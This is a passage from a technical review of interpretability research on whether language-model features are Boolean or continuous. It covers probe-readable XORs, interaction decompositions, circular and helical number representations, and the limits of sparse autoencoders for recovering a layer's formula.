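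If every readable XOR counted as a feature, models would have impractically many features, since N basic features have 2^N − N − 1 XORs of two or more features, or over a million for N = 20. Readable XORs could also make probes unreliable. As *Compressed Computation* explains, a probe trained to detect A on data where B is always false could equally well learn A XOR B, which matches A on all the training data but gives the opposite answer when B is true.

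Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem about random weights could explain the observation. A XOR B equals A + B − 2(A AND B), so a probe that can read A, B and their AND can also read their XOR. A wide enough random layer already makes pairwise ANDs readable, so these XORs could be readable even if the model learned none of them.

One of Marks's controls is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. When the model's weights were shuffled, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but they did no better than 75 percent on the XOR. This suggests that something about the trained weights makes the XOR easier for probes to detect. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a sufficiently wide layer and few active features.

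The XOR could still be a by-product of training. Suppose the model represents A by the vector u when B is absent and by a slightly different vector, u + d, when B is present. This could happen if both features rely on the same attention head, whose attention to one word leaves less for another. The activation is then

A·u + B·v + (A AND B)·d.

If d points partly in a new direction and the noise is small, a probe can use d to read the AND, and therefore the XOR. Marks gave the most weight to a related possibility, that probes combine weak signals from many useful features that happen to correlate with logical combinations of A and B.

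If unused XORs are easy to read, it may seem surprising that probes ever work on new kinds of data. *Compressed Computation* partly explains this with a toy network, where reading A XOR B takes weights twice as large in total as reading A does. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe would tend to learn A, though some penalties can reverse this preference. Marks also found that the basic features explained much more of the variation in the activations than their XOR did.

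To show that a model uses an XOR, an experimenter would have to change the activation along the XOR's direction while keeping A and B fixed, then check whether later computation changes as expected. Marks's experiments used only probes. Shi and colleagues also distinguish between properties that a probe can predict and properties that the model uses. Their review of the field describes neurons that respond to a compound word but not to other word pairs that share one of its words, as an AND of two words should, but these neurons also respond to unrelated phrases. A neuron can also detect something reliably while having little effect on the model. The review reports that removing a neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion.

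### Sums of AND and OR interactions

A group around Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University looks for logic in the relationship between a model's input and its output. The researchers hide some of the words in a prompt by replacing them with a neutral vector, and record the output v, usually the log-odds of a particular next word. Log-odds also avoid much of the distortion caused by the final softmax. For a set of words S, they define the AND interaction as

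I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where v(T) is the output when only the words in T are visible.

For two words, this matches the expression in the last row of the gate table. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses the example of "green hand", meaning a beginner. Suppose the output for "beginner" is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible, and 2 with both visible. The interaction of the two words is then 2 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7. Adding the two single-word effects to this gives 2, the output with both words visible.

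This always works, whatever the network computes. A prompt of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions and 2ⁿ subsets of words, so the formula has one adjustable number for each output it must match. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) notes that the formula's coefficients are the only ones that guarantee an exact match. Even random numbers assigned to the masked prompts could be written as a sum of AND interactions. Li and Zhang themselves warned that the interactions might be "just a mathematical transformation". They proposed counting interactions as concepts only if a few are enough to account for the output, the same ones recur across inputs and networks, and they consistently favour the same answer. Various small networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes met these requirements, though Li and Zhang also found extreme cases that did not.

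Later versions add OR interactions, which contribute when at least one word in a set is visible. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a review that calls the service terrible and the food awful, where either word is enough to indicate a negative opinion. OR interactions can make the description much shorter. An output that is 1 when any of ten words is visible and 0 otherwise takes 1,023 AND interactions to describe, each equal to 1 or −1, but only one OR interaction.

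Including OR interactions also means that many combinations of interactions fit the same outputs exactly, because ten words have 1,024 masked versions but 2,036 different AND and OR interactions. According to *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), the method chooses among these combinations by minimising a loss that favours few interactions, and it also removes a small amount of the output as noise. The resulting list is therefore short partly because the method searches for short lists. It is still evidence about the network, because an arbitrary set of 1,024 outputs would not have a short description.

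Language models seem to have short descriptions in terms of interactions between words. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that interactions involving many words were usually close to zero in OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, put the usual number of interactions at 50 to 150 per prompt. They chose ten words from each prompt and analyzed only those.

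Ren and colleagues proved that interactions are sparse if a network has no interactions above a certain size, its average output rises as more words become visible, and that output does not fall too sharply as words are hidden. They attribute the sparsity to the task, not to the network's architecture or to sparse features in its middle layers. By their account, sparse interactions are therefore not evidence of Boolean features inside a network.

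A simple graded function shows why. Suppose an input has ten words, each visible word adds 1 to a total, and the output is the square of that total. This function meets all three conditions. It has ten single-word interactions of 1 and 45 two-word interactions of 2, and the rest are exactly zero. Having 55 interactions puts it within the range that Lou and colleagues report for language models, yet it contains no gate or threshold, and the words look Boolean only because the experimenter either shows or hides each one.

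To test whether interactions transfer from one model to another, Lou and colleagues compared pairs of open models, including Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They counted an interaction as shared if it involved the same words and had the same sign in both models. On average, a pair shared 2 to 22 interactions per prediction, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one model. Among the more advanced models, the shared interactions still accounted for 61 to 77 percent of the output by the researchers' measure.

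That measure compares net effects. Suppose the shared interactions add up to 3, while the others contribute 5 in one direction and 4 in the other. The others then count as only 1, so the shared interactions make up 75 percent of the total, even though the others are three times as large before cancelling. Lou and colleagues interpret the cancelling interactions as noise, but an accurate description of a model's response to every masked prompt would still have to include them.

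The shared interactions also tend to involve few words. Some involve a single word, so they don't combine anything. Any two models that predict the same next word are likely to rely on the same informative words. Lou and colleagues did not test larger or closed models because the method requires running a model on many masked versions of each prompt. With ten words there are 1,024 versions, and each additional word doubles the number.

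## Features that take continuous values

Language models also represent quantities with more than two values, such as the day of the week, the sum of two numbers and the length of a line of text. Researchers have found models that store these as positions on a circle or another curve, and have changed a model's answer by changing the position. This is the strongest evidence that some features in production networks are not Boolean. But a set of Boolean features can cover a curve if each responds to one stretch of it, so finding a curve does not rule out Boolean features.

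### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched sparse autoencoder dictionaries for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped directions that point in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in the plot for one group, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century in the plots for two others. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

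To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, close to the 7 and 12 expected from guessing, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues then took the activation at the word for the starting day or month, changed its position on the circle, and set the rest of it to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the new day or month. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's score was then 2.58 higher than the old one's on average, or 2.01 higher when they used the plane that the autoencoder had found.

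The interventions, which each swapped one day for another, show that the models use the plane containing the circle, but not that they use the points between the days. Seven yes-or-no features, one per day, would give the same results. Engels and colleagues also moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded the model's top answer. The answer mostly depended on the angle, but with only seven possible answers, it could change only in jumps.

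They acknowledge that their first plots had nothing between neighbouring days, so they recorded Mistral 7B's activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations for the early phrase moved toward Sunday and those for the late phrase toward Tuesday, as one would expect if the circle represented time continuously.

### A weekday sum as a rotation

A circle suits this kind of sum because adding days becomes a rotation. If Monday is at 0° and each later day adds 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4°, then Friday is at 205.7°. Adding three days to Friday is a further turn of 154.3°, which brings the total to 360°, or Monday again.

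A network would work with coordinates instead of angles. If a is Friday's angle and b is the turn, then cos a = −0.90, sin a = −0.43, cos b = −0.90 and sin b = 0.43. The answer's coordinates are

- cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.81 + 0.19 = 1
- sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.39 − 0.39 = 0

and (1, 0) is the position of Monday. The calculation needs four products of graded numbers, however many positions the circle has. A Boolean network could instead use an AND for each of the 49 combinations of day and offset, and an OR of seven ANDs for each answer.

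### Adding numbers with periodic components

Models seem to use circles for ordinary addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. They approximated a model's activation for a number *a* with nine components: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. For each period, the cosine and sine give the number's position on a circle. Numbers with the same last digit, such as 27 and 47, have the same position on the circle with period 10. Together, the circles and the linear component *a* form a kind of helix.

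To test the description, they ran the model on one sum and replaced the first number's activation with that of a different number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Inserting only the nine-component helix approximation raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. Nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including integer division, where the principal components did better.

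Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotating these circles. In GPT-J, MLP layers 14 to 18 mostly read the two numbers and write the helix for their sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

Training on addition doesn't always produce such circles. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained on addition from scratch develop them when numbers span several tokens, because each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000. When each number is a single token, whether the circles appear depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

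The same mechanism apparently handles days and months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating the circle of months. On the circle with period 10, six is at 216° and eight is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is equivalent to 144°, the position of 4, the last digit of 14.

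The evidence comes from moving part of the layer-18 activation from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and never output a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is September. A circular representation of the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25.

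Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while setting the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 percent. Each neuron adds a vector in its own direction, scaled by its activation, and the total points to the answer's position on a circle, so the graded activations appear to matter.

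Whole numbers occupy only two positions on the circle with period 2, one for even numbers and one for odd. One of the 28 neurons responds only when both inputs are even, like an AND gate, and another responds when one is even and the other odd. Removing these two neurons shifted probability toward neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. A mechanism built mostly from graded quantities may therefore also contain a Boolean feature.

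### Counting the characters in a line

To predict where a line ends in text with a fixed line width, a model needs a count of the characters already in the line, although it receives tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

The model's layer-2 activations, averaged for each count from 1 to 150, formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation in these averages. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 neighbouring counts distinguishable, while a separate dimension for each count would use too many dimensions.

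Removing these dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a finer experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used a line that had reached 42 characters out of a limit of 50, where the next word was "aluminum". They could change whether the model started a new line by replacing the activation's position on the curve with the average for another character count.

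Attention heads compare the character count with the line width. Each of these heads rotates the count curve to line up with the width curve a few characters further on, so the two match strongly when the line is nearly full. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but different heads respond most at different distances, and the sum of their outputs separates the two cases.

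Gurnee and colleagues offer a second description of the curve. A sparse dictionary for the model contains ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts, two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. The researchers regard the curve and the features as two views of one object.

### Covering a circle with on-off detectors

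If the strengths of such features don't matter, the curve is a set of Boolean features. Suppose twelve on-off detectors cover a circle, each responding to an interval of 30°. The angles 1° and 29° both switch on the first detector, so a later layer can do no better than assume the middle, 15°. More detectors reduce the error but make computation more expensive:

| Detectors | Interval | Largest error | Average error | ANDs for adding any two positions |
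|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30° | 15° | 7.5° | 144 |
| 24 | 15° | 7.5° | 3.75° | 576 |
| 180 | 2° | 1° | 0.5° | 32,400 |

Addition can also double the error. Two angles of 29° add up to 58°, but two estimates of 15° add up to 30°.

Fewer detectors are needed if they overlap. Six detectors that each cover half the circle, with their edges staggered by 30°, also divide it into twelve intervals. If the ten counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were strictly on or off and overlapped only with their neighbours, they could form 19 patterns, ten with one feature on and nine with two. Each pattern would cover about eight of the 150 counts, and guessing the middle of that range would give a typical error of about 2.3 characters. The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained on early activations had a typical error of 5. On-off detectors could therefore represent the count about as precisely as those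 probes could estimate it.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) found that dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B cover other curves in a similar way. Among the features for calendar years, some respond to the last digit and others to the decade. Their strengths rise and fall smoothly, and there are many more of them than the curve has dimensions. But this division may come from the dictionary, whose training favours a few active directions at a time, so it is weak evidence that the model itself divides the curve into intervals.

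Boolean features can also be mistaken for a continuous one, because they can form a circle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 words occur in a passage. Every input was 0 or 1, yet the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. Months close together in the calendar tend to occur in the same passages, and the network saved space by giving them similar directions. A circle of months in a language model could likewise come from twelve yes-or-no features, one for each month.

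### Arithmetic by collections of rules

For arithmetic, the evidence for separate detectors comes from individual neurons. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B and three other models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each heuristic favours many answers, and the correct answer receives the most total support.

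For each of the four basic arithmetic operations, Nikankin and colleagues took the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama 3 8B and matched 91 percent of them to at least one rule. They then removed the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 percent, a larger drop than on other problems.

These neurons resemble interval detectors, but the matching procedure could not show that they take only two values. It checked whether at least about 60 percent of the problems that most strongly activated a neuron fitted a rule, and it ignored differences in activation strength. Even if the neurons did take only two values, adding up their support for each answer would be a form of voting rather than a logical operation.

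Rules and circles may also describe different stages of one computation. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(cos(36° × (a − 6)) − 0.9). The cosine varies gradually with period 10, but for whole numbers the neuron outputs 0.1 when a ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, so it converts a position on a circle into the rule "the last digit is 6". Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons with a line and cosines of this kind, and preserved roughly 75 percent of the neurons' contribution to accuracy.

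### Whether behaviour changes within an interval

The threshold test can distinguish on-off detectors from a continuous feature if the experimenter moves the activation along the curve in steps much smaller than one interval. With detectors, later layers should respond only when the activation crosses the edge of an interval, while with a continuous feature they should also respond steadily inside the interval.

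For days of the week, whether the output changes smoothly or in steps depends on the layer where the activation is changed. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations along a fitted circle in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the probability passed smoothly from each day to the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, did the same in layer 2, and the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly in between. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth result to layer 28 being near the output, where changes in the activation affect the scores almost directly. Their own path followed the fitted circle, so the steps can't come from cutting straight across it, as they might have in some earlier experiments on plateaus.

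Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. Adding a time of day shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they then moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving the activation equally far away from the circle's plane changed it by 1.1 to 1.8 hours. These results undermine the earlier evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

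In Llama 3.1 8B, the days look more like seven separate states than points on a continuous scale, but their strength still varies. For sentences like "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved toward the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands what causes plateaus, and that a concept with seven values is especially likely to produce discrete states.

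Temperature and colour are fairer tests because they have no natural steps. Bhalla and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B's answers changed smoothly as they moved activations between typical values of such concepts. The results for weekdays suggest repeating these experiments with changes made at early layers, since a smooth response to changes near the output is weak evidence of how the layers in between would respond.

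The decision to break a line is a poor test of whether a model represents character counts continuously, because the decision should switch abruptly either way. A better test is how the attention heads respond as the count changes within one feature's range. Gurnee and colleagues show smooth response curves for these heads, but the curves are averages over many prompts. If a detector switched at slightly different counts in different prompts, its average would also look smooth.

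The claim that all features are Boolean is no longer tenable. Models represent and use character counts and running sums, each of which takes dozens of values. These could be described as sets of Boolean detectors, each covering an interval of values, only if later layers ignored differences in a detector's strength within its interval, and no one has shown that they do. The share of features that are Boolean remains unknown, partly because researchers studied dates, numbers and positions, where they expected to find curves. Engels and colleagues searched more broadly, through 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2, but found few interpretable features with several dimensions. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

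## Identifying the features that a layer reads

Anyone who wants to state the formula for a layer inside a language model first has to find its variables, which were already known in the experiments on logical formulas. Sparse autoencoders are the obvious tool, but current ones miss features, divide them in ways the network may not, and give different results from one training run to the next. Each of these errors can produce a false formula.

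### A dictionary in place of the embedding

Adler and colleagues think of a layer's weight matrix as a product, W ≈ CD. D turns the incoming activations into a list with one entry per feature, and C contains the codes, which are in each feature's weights on the layer's neurons. Multiplying W by a matrix D* that undoes D leaves C. For the first layer, D* is the embedding, C₀, which is why W₁C₀ revealed the codes.

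For a later layer, they suggest using the decoder of a sparse autoencoder as D*, but they have not yet tried this. The decoder is the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, so it plays the same role as an embedding. They also propose working out each layer's features from the previous layer's codes, but don't yet have an algorithm for this.

To see what the substitution requires, write the incoming activation as x = D*f + c + e. Here f lists the feature strengths, c is a constant vector that the autoencoder always adds, and e is the part it fails to reconstruct. The neurons' totals are then

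Wx + b = (WD*)f + (Wc + b) + We.

WD* is the table of weights to read, and Wc + b sets the thresholds. This leaves out We, so the dictionary must be complete enough for We to be small. The dictionary must also have one column for each feature the network uses. It must be stable too, because a formula that changes when someone retrains the autoencoder mostly describes the autoencoder.

### What the dictionary leaves out

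In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on a middle layer of GPT-2. With 64 features active at a time, a top-k autoencoder accounted for 89.2 percent of the variance in the activations. Because variance measures squared lengths, the missing 10.8 percent corresponds to a vector that is typically about a third as long as the activation's distance from the average. The layer's neurons receive this missing vector as input along with the rest of the activation.

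More training data probably won't close this gap. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5 million to 500 million tokens. Those trained on 25 million tokens reconstructed activations about as well as those trained on 500 million.

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well without containing the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, the top-k type recovered 99.9 percent of them. Another type, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67 percent of the variance.

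They also ran a more realistic version, in which the most common feature was active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but the top-k type recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. The top-k result is less bad than it looks if that type found the most common 43 percent, because those features account for nearly 99 percent of all the times any feature was active. The most common 8 percent account for only about 55 percent.

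A rare feature can still be essential to a formula. Suppose a neuron computes A AND B AND C as ReLU(A + B + C − 2), and the dictionary lacks C. The remaining terms, A + B − 2, never exceed zero, so the recovered formula would predict that the neuron never activates.

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) avoid reconstruction error by splitting neurons. They collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, measure how much each earlier neuron contributed to each activation, and group the inputs with similar contributions. They then replace the neuron with one subunit per group and divide its incoming weights among the subunits, so that the subunits' totals add up to the neuron's original total. This keeps the network's output exactly the same, but so would a random division of the weights, so the unchanged output is no evidence that the subunits are the right ones. They tested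 the method on vision models. It also produces pieces of neurons, whereas D* needs a direction for each feature.

### One feature that looks like two

Suppose a neuron detects French words inside quotation marks by computing ReLU(French + quoted − 1). The dictionary has no feature for French, but it has one for French nouns and one for French verbs. If the neuron ignores whatever else distinguishes nouns from verbs, WD* gives each of the two features the weight that belongs to French. The recovered neuron is therefore ReLU(French noun + French verb + quoted − 1):

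| Word | French | Quoted | Real neuron | French noun | French verb | Recovered neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French noun in quotes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French verb in quotes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| French noun, no quotes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| English noun in quotes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French adverb in quotes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recovered formula is (French noun AND quoted) OR (French verb AND quoted). It is right about nouns and verbs, but it fails on adverbs and contains an OR that the network never computes. Someone reading only the weights would also find a third clause, French noun AND French verb. Testing the formula on text wouldn't show that this clause is false, because no word is both.

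Larger dictionaries tend to split features this way, as with the weekday feature that divides into separate days. They can also contain both a general feature and a specific one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature for words starting with L that may stay off for "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Researchers call this absorption. In the French example, a feature labelled "French" might stay off for verbs, so that it really means "French and not a verb". The formula would again contain a false OR, and one of its variables would also be mislabelled.

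Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data didn't reliably reduce absorption, and autoencoders trained on less data often did better. The Matryoshka autoencoder addresses absorption more directly by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, which makes general features more likely to stay whole.

Splitting also interferes with column matching, because split features usually have similar directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, then even in a layer with random weights their columns have a correlation of about 0.7, or 0.45 after taking absolute values. Column matching could then pair French nouns with French verbs even though the layer never combines them. This wasn't a problem in the small networks, where the embeddings were square.

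A split is harmless if one can detect and undo it. When two columns of WD* are nearly identical on every neuron, the layer treats the two features alike, and one can merge them into one variable. When the columns differ, the layer may distinguish the two features, such as nouns from verbs, and merging them would be a mistake.

### Different random starts, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired the features one to one to maximize similarity, once by input weights and once by output direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000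 features, the figure was 30 percent.

Across nine autoencoders, an average of about 35 percent of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the features that appeared in only one dictionary were still easy to interpret, so any one run probably misses meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

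Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement in a larger experiment. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared, again requiring a cosine similarity of 0.7 but comparing only the output directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs), and about 10 percent were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 percent).

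Formulas multiply the problem, because a clause reappears only if all its variables do. If each variable reappears independently, the chances are as follows:

| Model | Features that reappear | Clauses of two variables | Clauses of four variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| Pythia 160M | 42% | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-2 | 75% | 56% | 32% |

Gerasimov and colleagues offer two replies to the critics. The first is that unstable features matter little, because removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This is encouraging for formulas that use only stable features. But the damage is averaged over text, and unstable features are active on only about 0.18 percent of tokens, so one could still determine the output on the few inputs where it is active.

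They also reply that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differ. In an artificial test, they placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others almost always did. But in GPT-2 the region covers roughly 60 percent of the available dimensions by their measure, so two such regions would overlap a good deal by chance.

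Finding the right subspace isn't enough to recover a formula. If the directions for features A and B are at right angles, another dictionary could describe the same plane with the directions A + B and A − B. The Hadamard embedding produced mixtures of this kind, and matching their columns gave meaningless pairs.

Other designs are more stable but explain less of the variance. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of the active features, had only 0.3 percent unstable features, but it explained 83.3 percent of the variance, compared with 89.2 percent for a top-k autoencoder of similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling features from several runs, keeping the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly training the resulting dictionary, which explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Stable features can still be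 divided wrongly, since every run could split a French feature in the same way.

### Interpretable features from random directions

An autoencoder can produce features that look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found this by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights. One explanation is that random weights partly preserve the structure of the input text.

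Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2. Features from the random network could again get high interpretability scores, but few of them reappeared from run to run, whereas many features from the trained network did. Measuring stability across runs therefore revealed a failure that the interpretability scores did not.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They compared this version with ordinary autoencoders, mainly on Gemma-2-2B:

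| Measure | Ordinary | Kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a known concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted directions can still partly match real features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts also fell clearly.

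The result is still a serious reason for caution about using the decoder as D*. Suppose a dictionary direction is 0.8r + 0.6g, where r is random and g is the direction of a real feature. Its column in WD* is then 0.8Wr + 0.6Wg, and the random part usually affects the signs more than the feature does. A dictionary can therefore do well on all four measures and still be a poor substitute for the embedding. Korznikov and colleagues stress that they criticise the tests but do not reject autoencoders in general.

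### When recovery is possible in theory

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In one example, three features, A, B and C, share two dimensions. A has the first dimension to itself, and B and C point in opposite directions along the second. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the best autoencoder gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

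Part of this failure comes from the embedding. If B and C are Boolean and both are on, they cancel, and the activation is the same as when both are off, so no later layer could compute B AND C from that activation either.

The theorem is also less discouraging for the method of Adler and colleagues than for other uses, because reading WD* requires only the decoder. Cui and colleagues count a feature as recovered only if the autoencoder gives its correct strength, but in their analysis one of the best possible autoencoders has a decoder equal to the true embedding, apart from the order of the columns and some unused ones. However, other decoders may do equally well, and training could find one of those. Cui and colleagues prove that the solution is unique only in the limit where two features are almost never active together. Language-model dictionaries, with dozens or hundreds of features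 active at once, are far from that limit.

Ghosh and colleagues reach a similar condition by a different argument. They prove that, as the dataset grows, an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of it will find the same features as one trained on all of it, if training finds a best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. If several different dictionaries are equally good, more data can't determine which one the network uses.

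In practice, more data helps up to a point. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched those of a 500-million-token reference rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the share of unstable features stopped falling at about 8 percent, even with 10 billion tokens.

Better training methods may also help. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a method that adjusts each feature's bias so that the feature is active at a chosen rate, and a proof that the method can recover features. In a test, the method recovered nearly all of 4,096 artificial features in 128 dimensions. Each input contained only three of these features, so the result fits the theory that recovery is easiest when features are very sparse.

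### Comparing features with fake copies

With thousands of features to choose from, some will appear to be related to almost anything by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, which are fake features that imitate the real ones. The experiment used an autoencoder for Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative:

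1. Record the strengths of the 512 most active features on every sentence.
2. Give each feature a knockoff, a set of random values with the same correlations to the other features but no additional information about the labels.
3. Train one classifier on the real features and the knockoffs together. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the real feature's weight.
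4. Select the features whose difference is at least some threshold t.

A feature that gives the classifier no new information is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of differences at or below −t therefore estimates how many of the selected features are false positives. Enkhbayar chose the smallest t for which one plus this number was at most 10 percent of the number selected. This threshold was 0.158 and selected 129 features, so at most 11 features can have scored below their knockoffs by 0.158 or more.

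Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second half of this conclusion doesn't follow, because a feature for quotation marks could be real and have nothing to do with whether a review is positive. The method also limits false selections without limiting how many relevant features it misses. If two features carry the same information, for example because the dictionary has split one feature, the classifier may need only one of them. The knockoffs are generated as if feature strengths followed a normal distribution, but real strengths are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the 10 percent guarantee is only approximate.

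A more useful label for finding the features that a layer reads would be whether a particular neuron in that layer is active. The method would then estimate which dictionary features help predict when the neuron is active, but it still couldn't correct a feature that the dictionary had divided wrongly.

### Planted features and the sparsity setting

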